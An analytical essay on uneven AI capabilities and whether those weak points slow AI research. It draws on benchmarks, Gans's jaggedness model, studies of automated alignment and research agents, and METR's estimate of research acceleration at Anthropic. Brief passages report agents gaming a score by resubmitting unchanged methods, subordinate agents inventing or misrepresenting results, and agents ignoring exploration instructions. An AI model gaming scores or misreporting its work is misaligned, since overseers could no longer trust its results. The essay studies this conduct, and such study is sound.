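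*BrainBench* (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 trick questions. All eight models answered ten of the questions correctly every time, and none ever answered three others correctly. Some of the ten and some of the three use the same category of trick, so a model that reliably answers one question may still fail another of the same type. The study has no human comparison group, and people also fall for trick questions, such as the one about how many animals Moses took on the Ark.

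### Seeing, spelling and marking

Some of the widest remaining gaps between people and models are in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents 85 problems that require looking over a picture carefully, for example to count its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine problems, or 10.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 solved three, despite being strong at reasoning and coding. GPT-5.5 solved two even without the pictures. The models also tended to solve different problems, which would be odd if the order of difficulty were the same for all of them.

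*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in word puzzles that allowed "loll", 83.4 per cent of people found the word, while models missed it 98.3 per cent of the time. Across the puzzles, difficulty for people partly predicted difficulty for models. But difficulty was more similar between models than between any model and people, although the study measured the two kinds of similarity somewhat differently. If this holds more widely, models may share an order of difficulty that only partly overlaps with ours.

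Marking someone else's work is a more consequential simple task, because a system that does it badly can't be left to check its own research. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning while leaving the right answer in place. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, deleted a fact the solution needed, or substituted a circular argument. Nine models each solved at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems. Their accuracy in marking the spoiled solutions ranged from 25.2 per cent for o1 to 83.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5 at 51.6 per cent.

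In one case, the supposed solution to a problem about toy cars and trucks just stated that there must be 20 trucks, citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation that wasn't in the solution. Sun and colleagues found evidence that models often solve the problem themselves, find that the answers match, and then overlook or excuse the faulty reasoning.

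The 195 people in the study solved 80.8 per cent of their problems and marked 74.5 per cent of the spoiled solutions correctly, so they were nearly as good at marking as at solving. Their problems came only from the easier of the two main sources, which makes them look better in a direct comparison with the models. They were also close to chance on solutions with a missing step, though a lenient marker might reasonably forgive a gap in an otherwise correct solution. Still, the models solved the problems better than people did, and most of the models marked worse. This is the opposite of what one would expect given that people usually find it easier to judge an argument than to produce one.

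### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 games to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", in the words of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A player sees a 64 by 64 grid and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games with a total of 183 levels, and the foundation reserves another 110 games for official tests and competitions.

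The score measures economy as well as success. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs *a*, then, as *VISTA* (2026) sets out, the system's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. The human figure *h* is the number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level, measured on the better side of the median. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a level that people finish in ten actions. A system that takes 100 actions scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent, even though it solved the level. Later levels carry more weight in a game's score, which is capped at 100 per cent.

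When the foundation released the games in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent. The foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September on its standard harness, the software that shows a model each screen, passes on its moves and manages what it can remember.

Because the ratio is squared, these scores exaggerate both how bad the first systems were and how much later ones improved. If a system finished every level and used the same multiple of the human number of actions on each, a score of 0.50 per cent would mean it took about 14 times as many actions as people, 30.16 per cent about 1.8 times as many, and 62.7 per cent about 1.3 times as many. But a low score also reflects levels that the system never finished. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that action efficiency compares a system with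 humans and shouldn't serve as a definition of good reasoning.

The choice of harness affects a model's score as much as several months of progress. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, the foundation also tested it with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, and it scored 99.9 per cent. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other companies' models. Outside researchers have had similar success on the public games. *Tycho* (2026) describes agents that write programs to model how each game works, and these agents reached the maximum score on many of the 25 games.

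The result depends on whether "system" means the model alone or the model plus the software around it, as it does when a model uses a calculator for sums. A model's trouble remembering what happened 200 moves ago may disappear when a program keeps notes for it. That weakness would hardly slow AI research, because engineers could supply the program or the system could write it. But a score that depends on software the developer designed is weaker evidence of whether the model itself has learned to explore unfamiliar situations.

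### Averages and local failures

Even a model with a high average may be unreliable on the tasks a particular user brings to it. The economist Joshua Gans offers a mathematical account of this. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, asks the reader to picture a bridge resting on pylons, with safe short spans of two metres alternating with weak long ones of eight. The average span is five metres. But someone walking across spends 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

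0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

The pylons represent tasks for which the model has the right answer, and the spans those in between, where it has to estimate the answer from the nearest pylons. A point chosen at random is more likely to fall in a large gap than in a small one, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox.

In the full model, known points fall at random along a line with density λ, and the correct answer wanders unpredictably between them. At a task *x* between known points at *a* and *b*, the model's expected squared error is

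σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at either end of a gap and largest in the middle. Its average over the gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. The average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages 2/λ, so users encounter on average twice the error calculated from the average gap.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to one and four metres, but the walker still covers 80 per cent of the distance on the longer ones. Gans concludes that scaling up a model makes it more reliable without changing the pattern of its unevenness, and suggests that this is why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

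The conclusion is less discouraging than it sounds if what matters is a fixed standard of reliability. In Gans's model, the share of tasks that fall in gaps longer than *L* is

(1 + λL) × e^(−λL)

With λ at 1 and *L* at 4, this is about 9 per cent. Doubling λ reduces it to 0.3 per cent, so about a thirtieth as many tasks fail the standard, although the relative unevenness is unchanged. The result also depends on new knowledge landing at random. Developers who deliberately train on the worst failures would shrink the largest gaps fastest, while developers who train mostly on mathematics and code might not narrow some gaps at all. Gans doesn't fit his theoretical model to measurements of any AI system. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users meet them would avoid the inspection paradox.

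Repeated testing gives some direct evidence that failures cluster. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score, which gives credit only when a model follows all ten instructions in a group of closely similar ones. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 fell from 96 to 88 per cent and Qwen3-32B from 83.1 to 40 per cent. If the failures had been independent, the stricter scores would have been about 66 and 16 per cent (0.96¹⁰ and 0.831¹⁰). The models must therefore have been reliable on some groups of instructions and unreliable on others, which is roughly what Gans's gaps would produce.

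Time horizons seem to show a similar weakness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's estimate that this model, from late 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 4 hours and 49 minutes. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, it needed tasks as short as 27 minutes, about the same as older models. This gap does not prove that the model was erratic on easy work.

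But any gradual decline in success produces a gap. Suppose a system makes fatal errors at a constant rate as it works, so that it is equally reliable from one minute to the next. Its 80 per cent horizon will then be

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

of its 50 per cent horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, with no unevenness at all. The reported 27 minutes is a good deal shorter, so a constant error rate doesn't explain the whole gap. One possibility is that some tasks of every length were beyond the model. If 16 per cent were, and errors on the remainder came at a constant rate, the 80 per cent horizon would be almost exactly 27 minutes.

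This fits the idea that the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for a machine, but other explanations would fit two numbers equally well. The Decoder also notes that the estimate is based on few samples, and METR attributed the upper end of its range for the 50 per cent figure, more than 20 hours, to noise. The time horizon was never meant to measure elementary tasks. Measuring a model's reliability on those would require a large set of tasks lasting a minute or two, each attempted many times.

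### Whether one factor lies behind the scores

If AI systems had something like the human *g*, a good score on research tasks would be evidence of a good score on simple arithmetic. Researchers who applied psychologists' methods to benchmark results found that scores tend to rise together. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single component captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation among publicly available models on standard benchmarks, whereas one factor typically explains about half the variation in human IQ tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

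The size of the first factor depends partly on which tests are included. Suppose that models have two unrelated abilities, and that any two tests of the same ability correlate at 0.8. With five tests of each ability, the first factor explains 42 per cent of the variance. With eight tests of one and two of the other, it explains 66 per cent, even though the models are no more general, because more of the tests measure the same ability.

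Real collections of benchmarks are lopsided in this way. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 15,934 research papers on language models into 14 areas of ability. Of these papers, 22.3 per cent directly studied the meaning of language and 21.3 per cent studied reasoning, while six areas each appeared in fewer than 2 per cent. An analysis based on the available benchmarks will therefore include many tests of reasoning and few tests of the areas researchers have neglected.

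The results also depend on which models are compared. SaliTrap sorts its impossible requests into four types. In a calculation from its published scores, one component accounts for about 91 per cent of the variance across the 12 models. That figure may overstate the strength of any general factor, because the four types are variations on a single trick and the models range from very weak to fairly strong. But among the four best models, the two GPT models were better than Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 at spotting a missing prerequisite, such as a spoon that can't hold water, and worse at spotting impossible timing. Across these four, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.57.

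Four models are far too few for a firm estimate, but the reason for the change applies to other samples too. Larger models trained with more computing power do better at nearly everything, so a sample that mixes large and small models will show a strong common factor. This factor supports the forecast that a much more capable system will be better than today's systems at most simple tasks. It is much less useful for predicting which simple tasks the best available system will fail, because the best systems all score near the top on this factor and differ in other ways.

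### Whether unevenness is shrinking or moving

The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose could in principle settle whether models are becoming more even. They define its trend as the change from one generation to the next:

ΔJ = Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁

A negative value means the profile has become smoother. In the example, the index fell between the two Gemini models because the visual puzzle score rose from 41 to 75 per cent while the mathematics contest score rose only from 13.2 to 14.25.

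The contest has a maximum of 15, however. A model with full marks would be 2.5 standard deviations above the human experts on the contest and 1.57 above the human average on the puzzles, which gives an index of about 0.47. The index for these two tests must therefore fall as models approach full marks, because the tests can't measure any improvement beyond that. Models will then look smoother even if their underlying abilities are drifting further apart.

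The result also depends on the choice of tasks. Morris and colleagues describe choosing them by abilities from psychology such as memory and reasoning, by practical skills such as writing and coding, or by what people actually use AI for. They also recommend comparing the jaggedness that benchmarks show with what users perceive, since the two may differ. A profile of practical skills would be the most useful for judging how well suited a system is to AI research, but it might leave out the elementary tasks that those skills include.

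On tasks that stay the same, the gaps are shrinking. GPT-3 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, while the best current models made no errors in a test of 100-digit addition. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent in six months. Newer models are also much better at marking flawed solutions, a skill developers had less obvious reason to train.

As models master one set of easy tasks, researchers find or construct others that the same models do badly, such as SaliTrap's impossible requests and the picture-counting exam. Because the researchers were looking for failures, finding them doesn't show that failures are as common as before. There are so many possible tasks that a determined search could find weak points even in a system that was reliable almost everywhere, just as optical illusions reveal weak points in human vision.

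Both changes are therefore happening, but there is better evidence that the unevenness is shrinking than about how much of it remains. Nobody has given successive models the same large, representative sample of elementary tasks, which Narayanan noted was missing from discussions of Moravec's paradox. The existing results favour a weak form of step 2, in which greater general ability makes most simple tasks easier. They count against the strong form, since Claude Fable 5 marked flawed mathematics better than the average person in the study but solved only three of 85 picture problems that people found easy.

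## Measurements of whether weak points hold back AI research

Claude Fable 5's trouble with picture problems doesn't necessarily slow down AI research. That research has roughly four parts: choosing a question, writing code, running experiments and judging what the results mean. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AI speeds up least limit how much the whole process speeds up.

### Writing code

Most of the figures on coding come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and describe its own staff. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to its programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview quadrupled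 their output. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since METR has found that developers tend to overestimate such gains.

Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done, though not necessarily eight times as much. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Kwa is a researcher at METR, and his colleagues partly disagree with him.

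The constant-elasticity function shows why the inference is plausible. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and that she divides her time in the best way as coding gets faster. The table shows how much faster her coding must have become if she now writes eight times as much code, and how this affects her research.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding | Gain in research output |
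|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

The gain depends much more on how she spent her time before than on the elasticity, which hardly affects it. At an elasticity of 1, the gain is exactly 2 (the cube root of 8) if coding took only a third of her time, and about 1.5 if it took a fifth.

The table leaves out the extreme case in which every piece of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, as a reader commented on Kwa's note, a researcher who spent half her time on code could at most double her code output, even if coding became instantaneous, because she would run out of time for the other work. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that the other work is not a strict bottleneck or that much of the extra code contributes little. Another reader's experience resembled the second possibility. He could test more product ideas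 at lower cost, but found good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic also reports a 52-fold speed-up on one task, making a piece of training code run faster. Like the count of merged code, this is the company's own figure. It shows great skill at a kind of work that can be scored by timing the code.

### Experiments with a score to raise

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 run experiments with very little human help. The agents had to retrain small language models to remove ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

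Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and receive a score. It then posted the result for the other agents to see and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

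The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so an agent could not succeed by improving only one. If a method closes 50 per cent of the gap on one benchmark, 40 per cent on another and none on a third, the ordinary average is 30 per cent but the geometric mean is zero.

For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

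Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods received scores with a random error of two percentage points, the highest score would be about five points too high. The comparison is stronger evidence that agents can try many methods cheaply than that their ideas are better than people's.

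Another result is more informative about bottlenecks. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. Once people had set the goal and built the tests, the agents didn't need a person to choose the approach.

The agents were also as similar to one another as Lambert would expect. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic technique. Their scores still rose. Two extra agents that had to propose more novel methods matched or beat the others on the benchmarks. In a wider audit, one of the novel methods did much better than the usual approach and the other did worse.

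The short experiments helped a great deal. With half an hour of training per attempt, five agents can try 150 methods in two days. If each attempt took three days, the same agents would need three months. Chen and colleagues expect such delays in research on faults that appear only after a model has been working on its own for days. Better agents could choose their experiments more carefully, but they could not shorten a test that has to run for three days.

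Another test came closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best model trained this way scored 65 per cent on the study's measure of alignment, while the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The measure covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

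### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Toner and Narayanan, gave agents a task with no numerical measure of success. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble a model's training data.

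An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It had $3,000 of credit for using AI models, separate computing time for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the work as they would any conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checked their results. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

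Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, on small or artificial data sets, and gave them up too soon when early tests went badly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper claiming that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Its reviewer objected that a few failed attempts could not support such a broad conclusion.

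Criticism didn't help much either. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance, and to several outside reviewing tools. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both had time to. Both also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool.

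Some of the mistakes were elementary. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent, though they could check the balance and the clock at any time. They ignored instructions about how long to explore. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have gotten them rejected without review.

This comes close to the sceptic's test suggested earlier, which counts the elementary errors left in an agent's finished research. The agents did poorly on it, but their papers failed for other reasons. The extra page didn't affect the quality of the experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that spending the rest of the money would have changed the verdicts, because the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not their number. Checking also worked in one respect, since the agent in charge caught all five cases in which subordinate agents invented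 or misrepresented results.

Kirgis and colleagues see a connection between the agents' failure to rethink their plans and the failure to question the premise of a request, which trick questions expose. If they are right, the car-wash answers and the rejected papers have a common cause, and a simple question can reveal a weakness that matters in research. But they did not test this, and their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, were locked into an early belief or had some other problem.

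The researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found a real data set, whereas the first agent had relied on artificial ones, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper, so they could not simply report failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These limitations are unlikely to have turned good papers into clear rejections, but they make the study a poor guide to how often agents would fail on other questions.

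### Why one model did well and badly

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the different results. The most obvious explanation is that Chen and colleagues' agents had a score to raise. A score shows when an idea has failed and by how much, and it lets an agent compare the idea with every other attempt. An agent without a score has to judge for itself whether a bad result means that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too small.

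The studies also differed in how the agents worked and what counted as success. Chen and colleagues' agents began each attempt in a fresh session and could see what four others had tried. Each of Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked through a single long project and accumulated decisions that it tended not to undo, so better software might remove some of the failures. Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded if they improved a small model, even if the method wasn't original, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to produce something worth publishing.

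Together, the studies indicate that current agents can write code, run experiments and propose sensible first approaches. They do badly at deciding what a disappointing result means and whether to start again, unless they can decide by a numerical score.

The AI reviewers' verdicts suggest a possible remedy, which is to train agents to write papers that such reviewers would accept, but this would work only if the reviewers can recognise good research. Both papers in the study deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The agents' own reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Models in Sun and colleagues' study were similarly lenient when marking flawed mathematics.

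However, poor judgement need not slow research down. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated AI safety research, much of which has no clear test of success, could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers could then be wrongly confident that their next model is safe. A weak ability slows a project only if someone waits until the work it affects is right, so errors that nobody notices cause no delay.

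Cheating poses a milder version of the same problem. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

### The pace at one company

Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much the development of leading AI systems depends on open-ended research, as opposed to raising well-defined scores. If it depends very little on open-ended research, the weakness they found will hardly matter. One way to avoid this question is to measure how fast an AI company's models are improving overall, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to do.

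In May, METR said that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, and that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to do all of it.

For the new assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

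In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on the removed evidence. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of what follows. METR also says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

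The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

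| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with a literal reading of the headline. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The headline result also depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting change of pace.

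METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, guessing its share at about 80 per cent. If so, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and its help alone would make the company's models improve about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It is less sure about other causes, which it thinks played a large part in late 2025.

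New methods can speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and attributed this to the arrival of reasoning models.

Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than this. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and they were estimating their own productivity rather than the company's. Even if they were right about their own work, the company might gain much less, because employees might all be waiting for the same chips or producing many more ideas of which only a few are useful. A bottleneck could explain a large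 gap between reported individual gains and company-wide gains, but so could people overrating their tools.

### What METR found about weak points

METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by doing whole projects alone, although METR saw signs that independent work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This agrees with what Kirgis and colleagues found. It also shows that AI can speed up research considerably despite such a weakness, because people can supply the judgement while AI does much of the rest.

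METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no sign of any that would block further progress in the next 12 months. It considered limits on better algorithms, on data, and on computing power for training and experiments. It didn't list a shortage of good research judgement separately, though such a shortage would presumably slow progress on algorithms. METR isn't confident in the finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public report.

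The benchmark index is biased because it consists of well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed on such tasks. Models could improve twice as fast on the index without improving any faster at knowing when to abandon an idea.

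In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and independent computer work than Epoch's original, whose upper end depends more on mathematics. He thinks those skills matter more than mathematics for starting a feedback loop, so he watches Anthropic's index most closely. He is probably right about what starts a loop, but whether it can keep going depends on the skills that the index doesn't measure.

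Anthropic's public statements understated how much AI was speeding up its research. Its public risk report in August said that the speed-up was significant but not yet a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version stated this less confidently, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR says the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

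McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by arguing that others would learn how to go faster from details of the speed-up. He promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### Why the numbers don't fit Amdahl's law

It is tempting to combine Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up with METR's 1.9 to find out how much of the research AI has taken over. If AI does a share *p* of the work 52 times as fast and the whole goes 1.9 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives

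1.9 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/52), so p ≈ 0.48

This calculation is wrong in two ways, but it implies that AI speeds up just under half of the work. If that were true, even infinitely fast AI would make research at Anthropic only about 1.93 times as fast as it would be without AI. Research there would already have gained nearly all the speed it could, which would strongly support the sceptics.

The 52-fold figure measures how much faster the finished program runs, but Amdahl's law is about how much faster the worker gets the work done. A researcher could take an hour or a month to make a program run 52 times as fast. The figure also comes from a single task that suits AI well, and there is no reason to think the rest of the coding has sped up equally.

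The 1.9 is also the wrong kind of number for Amdahl's law, because it compares how fast benchmark scores rise, while the law concerns the time needed for a fixed piece of work. Part of the rise in scores comes from computing power, which METR says did not start growing faster. If computing power had accounted for half of the earlier progress and continued to contribute at the old rate, the other half would have had to speed up 2.8-fold for overall progress to speed up 1.9-fold.

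Extra research also brings diminishing returns. With the exponent of 0.6 used earlier for duplicated work, raising the pace of progress 1.9-fold takes about 2.9 times as much research. But some of the acceleration has nothing to do with AI, which lowers the estimate. The value of *p* also changes as researchers hand new tasks to AI.

Anthropic's measure of how much research Claude "leads" looks more like the *p* in Amdahl's law. In September 2026 the company reported that this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The share measures who leads the work rather than how long it takes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest went at the old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast overall. If the shares correspond roughly to time, then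 most of a doubling in speed has to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead, as METR's interviewees said.

### Two readings of a doubled pace

Sceptics can point out that a faster pace is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback loop at 9 per cent per index point, but it would have to be 15 per cent, or about 1.7 times as strong, to sustain itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. The difference between the two estimates suggests how uncertain any such figure is. Cunningham and colleagues also want more data on where AI is weaker than human researchers, which Kirgis and colleagues hope their method will help to provide.

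Mowshowitz writes that METR's report led many people to expect an explosion sooner, though he changed his own forecast only slightly because he had already expected something similar. He notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic may already have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

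Extrapolating to a fast takeoff requires more than a single doubling of the pace of progress. If getting from human-level to vastly superhuman AI takes ten years at the old pace, it takes a little over five at 1.9 times that pace. If the pace instead starts at double and keeps doubling every year, the same progress takes about two years and two months. That is extremely quick by ordinary standards but still longer than a fast takeoff, which would require the pace to grow even faster.

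It could do so if automation is nearly complete. In the earlier example of a project with ten equal tasks, the work goes twice as fast once AI has taken over five of them, and most of the gain comes when it takes over the last. The pace would therefore double by the halfway point of a sudden takeoff, but it would also double if the remaining tasks then stayed hard to automate for decades.

The share of research that Claude leads seems to support the first possibility. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The share was 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, and an S-shaped curve through those points would reach 92 per cent by February 2027, even sooner than Todd expects. But this projection holds only if the remaining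 work resembles the work Claude has already taken over. If researchers hand over the best-specified projects first, the remaining ones will increasingly involve the decisions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents made badly.

There is very little evidence of how quickly agents are improving at those decisions. In pilot runs without written reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, so reasoning clearly helps. GPT-5.6 Sol's use of real data was another improvement. Yet all the runs, including the pilots, had the same basic failures. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its ability to do advanced AI research.
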